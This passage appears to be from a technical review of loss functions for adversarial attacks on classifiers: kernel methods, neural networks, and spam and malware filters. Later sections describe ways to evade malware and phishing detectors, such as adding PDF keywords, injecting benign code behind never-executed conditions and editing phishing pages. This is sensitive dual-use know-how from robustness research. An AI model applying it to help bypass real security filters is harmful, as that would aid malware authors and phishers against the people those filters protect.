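The ranking is uncertain because every attack used cross-entropy, which with ten classes differs most from the margin loss when the scores are small. Kernel ridge regression usually learns to output 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the true class and one rival are tied at 0.5 and the other eight classes score 0. The cross-entropy gradient lowers the true class's score with a weight of 0.85 but raises the rival's with a weight of only 0.15, and the rest of the weight goes to the eight classes that are far behind. The resulting attack is close to Han and Rubinstein's top-score attack, which succeeded only 24% of the time on a narrow kernel.

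The kernel widths are another reason for doubt. For logistic regression, the researchers considered four widths, which for a Gaussian kernel correspond to γ = 2, 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.03. Han and Rubinstein's two-class attacks on MNIST succeeded between 12% and 36% of the time at γ = 0.125, and even less often at γ = 0.5. In the 2026 study, narrower Laplacian kernels also tended to have higher robust accuracy, similar to the pattern the ratio attack overturned on MNIST.

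The researchers acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers. They consider this unlikely because kernel classifiers should have smooth loss surfaces. Smoothness rules out ripples, but the gradient can still point away from the nearest boundary.

Attacking the same trained classifiers again, with the same budgets, could resolve most of this. The new attack would maximise the score difference separately for each of the nine rivals, as Gowal and colleagues do, and start each search from many points, including some partway towards training images of the rival class. The ratio attack could be added wherever the scores are positive. If Gaussian kernel logistic regression stayed near 73%, its lead would look real. If it fell to the level of the other kernel classifiers, its lead came from the original attack. For the study's two-class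 comparisons, only the new starting points could make much difference. This diagnosis is an inference from how the losses work and from the older experiments, and does not show that the published ranking is wrong.

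## Loss comparisons on neural networks

The largest controlled comparisons of attack losses used neural networks, and only some of their findings carry over to linear classifiers. The last layer of a neural network classifier is linear. It computes one score per class from the features that the earlier layers produce, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Some effects of the attack loss arise after the scores are computed, so they can also occur in a linear classifier. Other effects depend on how the earlier layers make the scores nonlinear functions of the input.

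### Seven functions

Carlini and Wagner used the weighted form of the attack to compare seven penalties on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each attack had to make the network classify an image as a particular wrong digit, the target.

In the table, p_t and z_t are the target's probability and score, and p_o and z_o are the highest probability and score among the other classes. Softplus(u) is log(1 + exp(u)), a smooth version of max(0, u). The last two columns give the success rate and the average Euclidean size of the change for randomly chosen targets, under two ways of keeping pixel values valid. A change of variables makes invalid values impossible, while projection clips the pixels after each step.

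| Penalty | Acts on | Change of variables | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: −log p_t − 1 | probabilities | 100%; 4.35 | 100%; 4.11 |
| f2: max(0, p_o − p_t) | probabilities | 44%; 3.22 | 74%; 15.06 |
| f3: softplus(p_o − p_t) − log 2 | probabilities | 44%; 3.47 | 74%; 15.84 |
| f4: max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | probabilities | 55%; 4.03 | 71%; 7.60 |
| f5: −log(2p_t) | probabilities | 100%; 3.58 | 100%; 3.47 |
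| f6: max(0, z_o − z_t) | scores | 100%; 3.47 | 100%; 3.41 |
| f7: softplus(z_o − z_t) − log 2 | scores | 100%; 3.53 | 100%; 3.43 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for f2 probably reflects easier cases. Among the penalties that always succeeded, f6, the clipped score difference discussed earlier as the exact penalty, needed the smallest changes. With the change of variables, f7 and f5 needed changes only 2% and 3% larger. The three penalties that often failed use raw probabilities. The f5 penalty also uses probabilities, but it works well because its logarithm undoes most of the saturation.

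The formulas for f1 and f5 in the table are guesses at what Carlini and Wagner meant. Their printed f1 rewards making the target less likely, and their printed f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The corrected versions differ only by a constant, so they should perform almost equally. They didn't, so at least one correction is probably wrong. The result for f1 is therefore weak evidence against cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst performer.

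"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" traces the failures to the penalty weight c. On the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's score rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The search needs a huge c to start moving, but near the boundary the same c leaves the size of the change with almost no effect on the search. For f4, the average c was a million. The slope of f6 stays roughly constant along the line, so one moderate c works throughout.

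The same failure occurs in a linear classifier. In the running example, where the margin is 20 and the boundary is 4 units away, the exact minimiser of ½‖v‖² + c · f4 lies on the boundary for every c above 16. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the boundary only if c is above about 7 million. At that value of c, the slope just before the boundary is nearly 9 million, so any ordinary step size moves the input far past the boundary.

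### When the loss rounds to zero

Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's output probabilities and divides the scores by a constant during training but not afterwards. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use f6, succeeded on every image. In a logistic regression without regularisation, dividing the scores during training would multiply w and b by that constant, which would not move the boundary but could make an attack on cross-entropy stall.

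*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports the same problem in undefended networks. For many images that survived an attack, the cross-entropy was below 10⁻⁸, too small to compute the gradient accurately.

Their remedy keeps cross-entropy, but the attacker lowers the loss for the second most likely class instead of raising the loss for the true class. When the true class has nearly all the probability, the gradient of this loss is almost exactly that of the margin loss, so the remedy amounts to attacking the score difference. They also tried dividing the scores by a constant, which generally helped less.

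With a max-norm budget of 4/255, the remedy lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%, and under the fast gradient sign method from 28.66% to 9.93%. The fast gradient sign comparison is biased toward the remedy, because Lee and Chandrakasan applied it to the images on which the ordinary attack had failed, so they attacked those images twice. For PGD, they compensated by giving the ordinary attack extra random starts.

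On another network, the remedy lowered accuracy under the fast gradient sign method by 8.71 points without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and by 4.48 points with it. This difference fits an explanation based on the scale of the scores, which applies equally to linear classifiers. Lee and Chandrakasan also smoothed the networks' internal kinks, which linear classifiers don't have, during the attack. This usually changed accuracy under PGD by less than a point.

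### The difference of logits ratio

"Logits" is another name for a network's scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed an attack loss that does not depend on their scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the true-class score, the maximum runs over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator, with its minus sign, is the margin loss. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator by 10, so the ratio stays the same.

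Very large scores can weaken PGD with cross-entropy. In one experiment on a CIFAR-10 network with such scores, trained by a method called neural level sets, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack far more effective without changing the network's predictions. In a separate test, the network kept 79.67% accuracy against a cross-entropy attack and 41.16% against one that used a targeted version of DLR.

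As Le and colleagues prove, DLR shares an important property with the margin loss: it is negative when the classifier is right and never negative when it is wrong. An exact maximiser therefore finds an adversarial example if one exists. A gradient search may not, because the denominator changes its direction. If r is the size of the ratio while the classifier is still right, a step on DLR

- raises the leading rival's score with weight 1,
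- lowers the true class's score with weight 1 − r, and
- lowers the third-highest score with weight r.

Far from the boundary, r can be close to 1, and the search then hardly tries to lower the true class.

This can make the attack fail on a linear classifier with three classes. Suppose the attacker can change one feature by any δ from −6 to 6. The true class scores 10 − δ, rival A always scores 1, and rival B scores δ.

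| δ | True class | A | B | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 16 | 1 | −6 | −15 | −0.68 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −9 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | −8 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |

From δ = 0, ascent on the margin loss moves right and succeeds. Ascent on DLR moves left, because lowering B reduces the ratio's magnitude, and this leaves the classifier more confident in the correct class. The cross-entropy gradient also points right.

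With two classes there is no third-highest score, so DLR is undefined. The targeted version needs at least four classes.

### Rounding errors

The exponentials in cross-entropy can become too small for the computer to store. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) reports that this happens when the gap between the two highest scores exceeds about 17 in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. Most gaps in the neural level sets network were in the thousands, which is too large even for double precision.

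The attack can go wrong once the gap reaches about 17, because single precision then rounds the true class's probability to 1. If the software multiplies each class's score gradient by its own coefficient, the true class's coefficient becomes zero, and the attack only raises the rivals' scores. In a two-class linear classifier with a weight vector for each class, this can point the attack in the wrong direction, because adding the same vector to both weight vectors changes the direction that raises the rival's score without changing any decision.

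Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE, divides all the scores by the current gap before computing cross-entropy, so the gap is always 1. They compared it with three other losses, using 100-step PGD with the same momentum and decreasing step size for each. The table gives robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks with a max-norm budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the lowest published accuracy, which came from much longer attacks.

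| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |

Yu and Xu attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors, which is convincing for the first network but less so for the others. The hypersphere network's gaps were below 1 and the TRADES network's below about 10, far from the limit in single precision. Double precision should also have helped if rounding were the main problem, but switching between half, single and double precision hardly changed the result of ordinary PGD on the TRADES network.

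A better explanation may be that dividing by the gap changes the relative weight of each rival class. Suppose the true class scores 0 and two rivals score −0.1 and −0.6. Cross-entropy gives the first rival 1.6 times as much weight as the second. After division by the gap of 0.1, the rivals score −1 and −6, and the first gets 148 times as much weight. Near the boundary, MIFPE therefore behaves like the margin loss, while further away it lets more rivals influence the search. This would also explain why attacks with ordinary cross-entropy in Yu and Xu's plots came close to the boundary and then stalled on the correct side.

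This advantage exists only when there are at least three classes. As shown earlier, in a linear classifier with a single score, rounding the slope of the loss affects a sign step only if the slope rounds to zero.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed gap of 1 with one chosen to make the gradient as large as possible. With two classes, the best gap T satisfies T = 1 + exp(−T), which gives T ≈ 1.28 and a gradient less than 4% larger than at T = 1. The change made little difference on networks too. Robust accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of its value with the fixed gap, and it rose slightly on two ImageNet networks.

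Their comparison with the older losses is less controlled than it looks. The figures for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR match those in the 2023 paper to the last digit, although the stated step-size schedule is different, so they were probably copied from that paper.

### Switching losses during the attack

In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) isolated the effect of the loss more cleanly. They attacked 25 adversarially trained networks with 100 steps of PGD, always starting from the original image, with a fixed step size and no momentum or restarts.

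The margin loss beat cross-entropy on 22 networks, tied on one and lost on two. Its largest lead was 6.3 points and its largest deficit 1.2. DLR did worse than the margin loss on all 25, usually by less than a point. None of these networks appears to have had the extreme scores that DLR was designed for.

On every network, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR after 50 steps worked better than using any single loss. The table gives the average further drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the better of the two losses used alone.

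| Dataset | Cross-entropy, then margin loss | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet | 2.08 | 2.29 |

The larger gains in the last column are mostly due to a weaker baseline, since the two combinations ended at almost the same robust accuracy. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing, probably because the two losses are so similar.

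Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss can help or hurt on a linear classifier with three classes. In the modified one-feature example, where only rival B is within reach, a search from δ = 0.5 fails with the margin loss but reaches B with cross-entropy. In the original example, where only rival A is within reach, cross-entropy moves the search from δ = 0.5 to δ = 1, and the margin loss then keeps it there, although the margin loss alone would have succeeded.

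Antoniou and colleagues give their own linear example, in which the margin loss fails and switching succeeds. The example can't be right as printed, because the nearest boundary is 0.50 units from the input and the budget is 0.4.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also divides the attack into stages. The first lowers the true class's probability, and later ones raise the strongest rival's probability by lowering those of other classes. The motivation is the misranking described earlier. In the ten-class case, one altered image failed to fool the network at a cross-entropy of 1.196, while another version of the same image fooled it at only 1.057. The paper reports stronger attacks than earlier gradient-based methods.

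### Step size, restarts and targets

Croce and Hein varied the loss and the search method separately. APGD, their version of PGD, starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress slows. The table gives average robust accuracy over 43 networks.

| Search method | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

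Replacing cross-entropy lowered average accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while switching to APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. But judging by the results for individual networks, three of the 43 account for roughly two thirds of the gap between cross-entropy and DLR under APGD. One of the three kept 89.48% accuracy when attacked with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. Cross-entropy was slightly more effective on several other networks, including that of Mądry and colleagues. The choice of loss made little difference for networks trained to resist Euclidean perturbations.

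Yu and Xu found a similar pattern in a single network. Adding momentum and a decreasing step size lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points, while replacing cross-entropy with one of the other losses lowered it by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The caption names the neural level sets network, but the numbers match those for TRADES.

The choice of targets can matter more than either. Croce and Hein compared five random starts of untargeted DLR with nine targeted runs, one for each of the highest-scoring rival classes. On datasets other than handwritten digits, targeting gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, including one where it was 35.93% instead of 48.41%. Some of the difference comes from the extra runs, but the result agrees with Gowal and colleagues' theorem for linear classifiers.

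Using too few attack steps can also make one network look more robust than another. With five steps of PGD, Lee and Chandrakasan measured 7.11% accuracy for a network trained with heavy weight decay and 0.12% for one trained without it. With 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1%. Extra steps would not make this difference for a two-class linear classifier, because a single full sign step already gives the worst case.

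*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) is the broadest benchmark. It compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest changes that any of the attacks found, and the best possible score is 100%.

On ImageNet with a max-norm budget, the original code for APGD scored 39.1% using cross-entropy, and another library's version scored 97% using DLR. Something in the code other than the loss may explain part of this gap, because Cinà and colleagues did not run either program with the other's loss, and the two programs gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

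They also found that nearly all the top attacks ignore the gradient's length, and that none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. Restarts can hurt when the number of passes is limited. In one test, a third version of APGD, which used five random starts instead of one, scored 26% instead of 90.9% because it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

### Current practice

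Researchers now usually test networks with several losses. The most common choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with DLR. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes it, the standard version combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy and no target
- APGD with targeted DLR
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary
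- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. *CARD* (2026) reports results for PGD with cross-entropy and a 20-step attack on the margin loss alongside AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB because it is too weak on the paper's networks, but keeps cross-entropy and DLR. It also cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation.

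The standard AutoAttack does not work on a two-class classifier because its DLR loss needs more than two classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) had this problem when attacking networks that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot. Cross-entropy gave zero gradients even though the networks had no defence. The researchers kept only the numerator of DLR, which is the plain score difference, and the attack worked.

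*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure. APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce one network's accuracy to zero, even after extensive tuning and with a budget large enough to turn any image into any other. This result indicates a faulty attack under the check that Sotgiu and colleagues recommend. The researchers switched to the score difference for their experiments.

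## Spam and malware filters the attacker knows only in part

A spammer or malware author rarely knows the weights of the filter they want to evade. But they can usually collect similar emails or files, train their own classifier on them, and attack this surrogate instead. An attack that stops at the surrogate's boundary may not get the input across the real filter's boundary, so where an attack stops matters more here than in earlier sections.

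### The lowest score within a limit

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), the attacker minimizes the score within a limit on the change. This is the fixed-budget problem with the negative margin as the attack loss.

They reject stopping just past the boundary because the defender can undo the attack by adjusting the threshold slightly. In the running example, DeepFool stops at a score of −0.4. If the defender flags every score above −1, the filter catches that input. An attacker who uses the full Euclidean budget of 5 reaches −5 and still gets through. An attacker who minimizes the score doesn't need to know the threshold, because adding a constant to the score doesn't change which input scores lowest. The reverse hinge loss does depend on the threshold, since it goes flat there.

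### Staying close to benign examples

Biggio and colleagues add a second term to the objective, which becomes

score(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n known benign examples xᵢ. The function k shrinks with distance, h sets how quickly, and λ sets the weight of the term. The sum estimates how densely benign examples surround x, so the attack now favours inputs that resemble them.

They give two reasons for the term. Gradient descent on a curved score can end in a flat region where the filter still flags the input. The surrogate and the real filter may also disagree far from all training data, because training doesn't constrain the score there.

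The first problem appeared in the one-feature kernel example, where descent on the score from 0 with γ = 1 moves left, away from the boundary at 1.5. With a density term centred on the benign point at 2 (squared distance, h = 4 and λ = 2), the search moves right and crosses the boundary. With h = 1, the density term's gradient at 0 is much smaller, and λ would have to exceed 9 just to make the search move right.

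Against a known linear classifier, the density term can only make the attack less efficient, because the best change is already known and the term pulls the input away from it. Biggio and colleagues show this with a linear SVM that tells 3s from 7s. Without the term, the SVM misclassifies the altered 3 even though it barely resembles a 7. With the term, the score falls more slowly and the image ends up looking like a mixture of the two digits. This is a drawback for images, whose true class is supposed to stay the same, but not for malware, since a malicious file that resembles benign ones still carries its exploit.

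The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files. The classifiers counted about 100 structural keywords, such as /Comment. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. The researchers set the detection threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files. An attacker with partial knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 files that the real filter had labelled.

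The table combines these results with the fuller account in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*.

| Filter | Attacker's knowledge | Lowest score alone | Effect of adding the density term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | full | almost always evades with 5 to 10 added keywords | fewer evasions |
| Linear SVM | partial | slightly fewer evasions than with full knowledge | fewer evasions |
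| Gaussian SVM | full | fewer evasions than against the linear SVM | clearly more evasions at γ = 1 |
| Gaussian SVM | partial | slightly fewer evasions than with full knowledge | no significant gain |

For the Gaussian SVM, the density term helped when the attacker knew the filter exactly but not when the surrogate might have been unreliable, which supports the first reason for the term more than the second. Kernel width may explain part of the difference. The surrogates used a wider kernel (γ = 0.1), which is less likely to lead gradient descent in the wrong direction, so the density term would have had less to correct.

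The term made the biggest difference against neural networks, where plain gradient descent stalled on most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues used the network's output probability as the score, so at least some of the flatness in the score came from saturation of the final sigmoid. Lowering the value before the sigmoid instead would probably have reduced this flatness. The apparent robustness of these networks may be due in large part to the choice of attack loss.

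Against the linear SVM, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until it hit a cap of 100. As in the ℓ1 result from the fixed-budget section, the whole change goes to the feature with the largest weight. The number of additions needed also depends closely on the features. If a defender dropped that keyword, the attacker would have to use the next one, and might need many more than 5 to 10 additions. Biggio and colleagues question whether a detector should rely on a PDF's logical structure alone.

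A later paper, *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020), drops the density term, so there is no λ or h to tune, and runs the search twice instead. One run starts at the malicious input, and the other starts at the closest example that the filter accepts. The second run moves back towards the malicious input while staying on the accepted side. The attacker keeps whichever result is closer to the malicious input. In the one-feature example, the second run starts at 2 and moves back to 1.5, which is the smallest change that works.

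### How far past the boundary to go

Suppose the real filter is the classifier of the running example, with weights (3, 4) and constant −5, and the attacker's surrogate has weights (4, 3) and the same constant. The input (3, 4) is 4 units from the real boundary and 3.8 from the surrogate's. The attacker moves it straight towards the surrogate's boundary.

| Distance moved | Surrogate's score | Real filter's score |
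|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 4.17 | −1.83 | 0 |
| 5 | −6 | −4 |

An attacker who stops at the surrogate's boundary fails, because that boundary is too close and the surrogate's weights point in a slightly wrong direction. If θ is the angle between the weight vectors of the surrogate and the real filter, the attacker has to move the distance to the real boundary divided by cos θ, here 4/0.96. At 60 degrees this would be twice the distance to the real boundary, and at 90 degrees or more the attack would never succeed.

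The extra depth helps protect the attacker against differences between the real filter and their estimate of it, but it requires a larger change to the sample. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, a required confidence κ of just over 1.83 would have been enough here. An attacker who can't see the real filter doesn't know that number, so the natural choice is to use the whole available budget.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the same relation for any differentiable classifier by treating the loss as linear around the input. With a Euclidean budget ε, the attack raises the real filter's loss by

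ε · (length of the real filter's gradient) · cos θ,

where θ is now the angle between the two gradients. For a two-class linear surrogate, no choice of attack loss changes θ, as long as the loss has a usable slope. The loss only affects how far the input goes. To improve the direction, the attacker needs a better surrogate.

The experiments tested transfer among linear and Gaussian SVMs, logistic and ridge regression, neural networks and random forests. One task was telling handwritten 8s from 9s, with separate training images for surrogate and target. The other was detecting Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features, where the attacker could add up to 30 features per app. Attacks computed on strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when the digit surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. The angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients was a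 good predictor of transfer.

Smaller changes were also enough to fool weakly regularised surrogates. An attacker who stopped at the boundary of such a surrogate would therefore stop early, as well as following a less reliable direction.

These results don't measure the benefit of moving samples further past the decision boundary, because every attack in the study maximised the negative margin within a budget. Demontis and colleagues contrast these attacks with smallest-change attacks in a diagram, and describe it as widely acknowledged that high-confidence attacks transfer better. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, similarly recommends minimal changes for studying how sensitive a classifier is and maximum-confidence attacks for testing its security.

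*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* suggests, as an intuition, that an attack that barely crosses a surrogate's boundary would only rarely fool the true classifier. "Rarely" may be too strong. If the surrogate's boundary is as likely to lie beyond the true one as in front of it, such an attack should work about half the time, or somewhat less once the error in direction is included.

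A direct test would run both objectives on the same surrogate, then count how many inputs get past the same hidden filter and measure how much each attack changed them. Without measuring the changes, the comparison would mostly favor the attack that changes inputs more.

### A direction that works against every separating classifier

Perdomo and Singer's attacker faced a known, finite set of classifiers. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) considers every linear classifier that correctly classifies a given set of training points. It proves that one direction, the weight vector w* of the maximum-margin classifier, works against all of them. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point.

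The proof is short. SVM theory gives

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

Take any other linear classifier, with weights w and constant b, whose margin is at least γ > 0 on every training point. Then

w·w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0.

Adding b inside the sum changes nothing, because the αᵢ yᵢ add up to zero. So moving an input with label y along −y w* always lowers its margin under the other classifier. For an input with margin m, the change −c y w* causes an error whenever

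c > m / (γ Σ αᵢ).

The bound can also be stated as a distance. Let D be the distance from the maximum-margin boundary to the nearest training point, d the distance from the attacked input to the other classifier's boundary, and d₀ the distance from that other boundary to its nearest training point. A change longer than D · d/d₀ is always enough.

For the training point nearest the other classifier's boundary, d equals d₀, so any move longer than D works whichever classifier the defender chose. Charles and colleagues wrongly go on to say that one fixed size is enough for every training point. Take training points (1, 0) and (5, 5) with label +1, and (−1, 0) with label −1. The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical axis, and D is 1. A classifier with the score 0.1x₁ + x₂ also gets all three points right. Moving left, (1, 0) reaches this classifier's boundary after 1 unit, but (5, 5) needs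 55 units, even though it is only about 5.5 units from the boundary. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 raises the 55 to 505, and the distance grows without limit as the coefficient approaches 0.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the direction eventually works, but not that it works within a realistic budget. This may be why it doesn't contradict Demontis and colleagues' finding that strongly regularised SVMs make better surrogates. On separable data, the weakly regularised SVM comes closest to the maximum-margin classifier, but their experiments measured average success at fixed budgets, against targets trained on other data.

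A second theorem covers two linear classifiers without constants, trained on separate samples of n points from the same source. Suppose each has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ρ of its own sample, no input is longer than R, and neither weight vector is longer than B. Then with probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction works against both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

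points from each sample. With n = 10,000, ρ = 5% and BR = 10, that is 5,786 points. With BR = 50 the expression is negative and guarantees nothing. The direction also depends on which points both classifiers get right, so an attacker who can't query the real filter may be unable to compute it.

### Changes that leave a working file

In both theorems, the attacker can move the input freely, but a malware author needs a program that still runs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) attacks a linear SVM that detects Android malware from the presence or absence of features such as permissions and web addresses. The attack copies pieces of code from benign apps into the malware, behind a condition that is never true, so the new code never runs. The attacker adds the pieces in order of how much each lowers the SVM's score.

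Each piece of copied code also brings in the code it depends on, which adds other features, some of which may raise the app's score. If the planned change barely crosses the boundary, a few of these unplanned features can move the app back to the malware side. This is a second reason to go further past the boundary, and it applies even if the attacker knows the filter exactly.

The paper compares two stopping rules. The low-confidence attack stops as soon as the SVM accepts the app, while the high-confidence attack continues until the score falls within the middle range of scores for benign apps. It stops there because unnecessary code makes an app more suspicious and the copying more likely to fail.

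Both attacks succeeded on every app that the code-copying software could process, and did so again on a hardened SVM with more evenly spread weights, so the success rates can't show which rule is better. The comparison would be more informative if the attacker had only a surrogate, because the extra depth should matter then.

The best input against a known two-class filter does not depend on the attack loss, even when the attacker is limited to valid changes, because the fixed-budget argument covers any set of allowed changes. The loss can still affect the search for that input.

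Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, attack neural networks that classify rows of a table, in three stages:

1. They mine the training data for combinations of values that rarely or never occur together.
2. They run a version of PGD on cross-entropy that scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features and keeps categories valid. It stops at the first misclassification. Repeated runs then freeze the least useful features, so that the attack changes as few as possible.
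3. A constraint solver adjusts the result until it satisfies the mined rules.

They tested it on datasets of phishing pages, bank customers and personal incomes, with two network designs. On all three, it produced more inputs that were both misclassified and valid under the mined rules than earlier attacks did.

Stopping at the first misclassification is risky when a repair step follows. In a test on the phishing data with a different set of mined rules, 77.7% of the altered inputs were valid and misclassified before the repair. After it, all were valid, but only 87.6% were misclassified. Some of the remaining 12.4% may have crossed the boundary by so little that the repair moved them back. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't try pushing inputs further past the boundary before the repair, so the size of this effect is unknown.

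They didn't vary the loss either. All three datasets have two classes, so for numerical features the sign steps would be the same with the negative margin as with cross-entropy, apart from rounding. For categorical features, however, the attack picks a new category by adding up the gradients from all the steps so far, so their lengths matter. Cross-entropy gives little weight to steps taken while the network is still confident, whereas the negative margin would weight every step's score gradient equally. On a network, the two losses could therefore choose different categories.

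Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn the altered rows back into real web pages by manually editing the code and addresses of 11 phishing pages that their network had detected. The best variants of the attack got about 55% of the pages past the network without changing how they looked. Adding the mined rules worked no better than just limiting the number of changed features, because the rules missed subtle dependencies, such as those between different proportions of links on a page.
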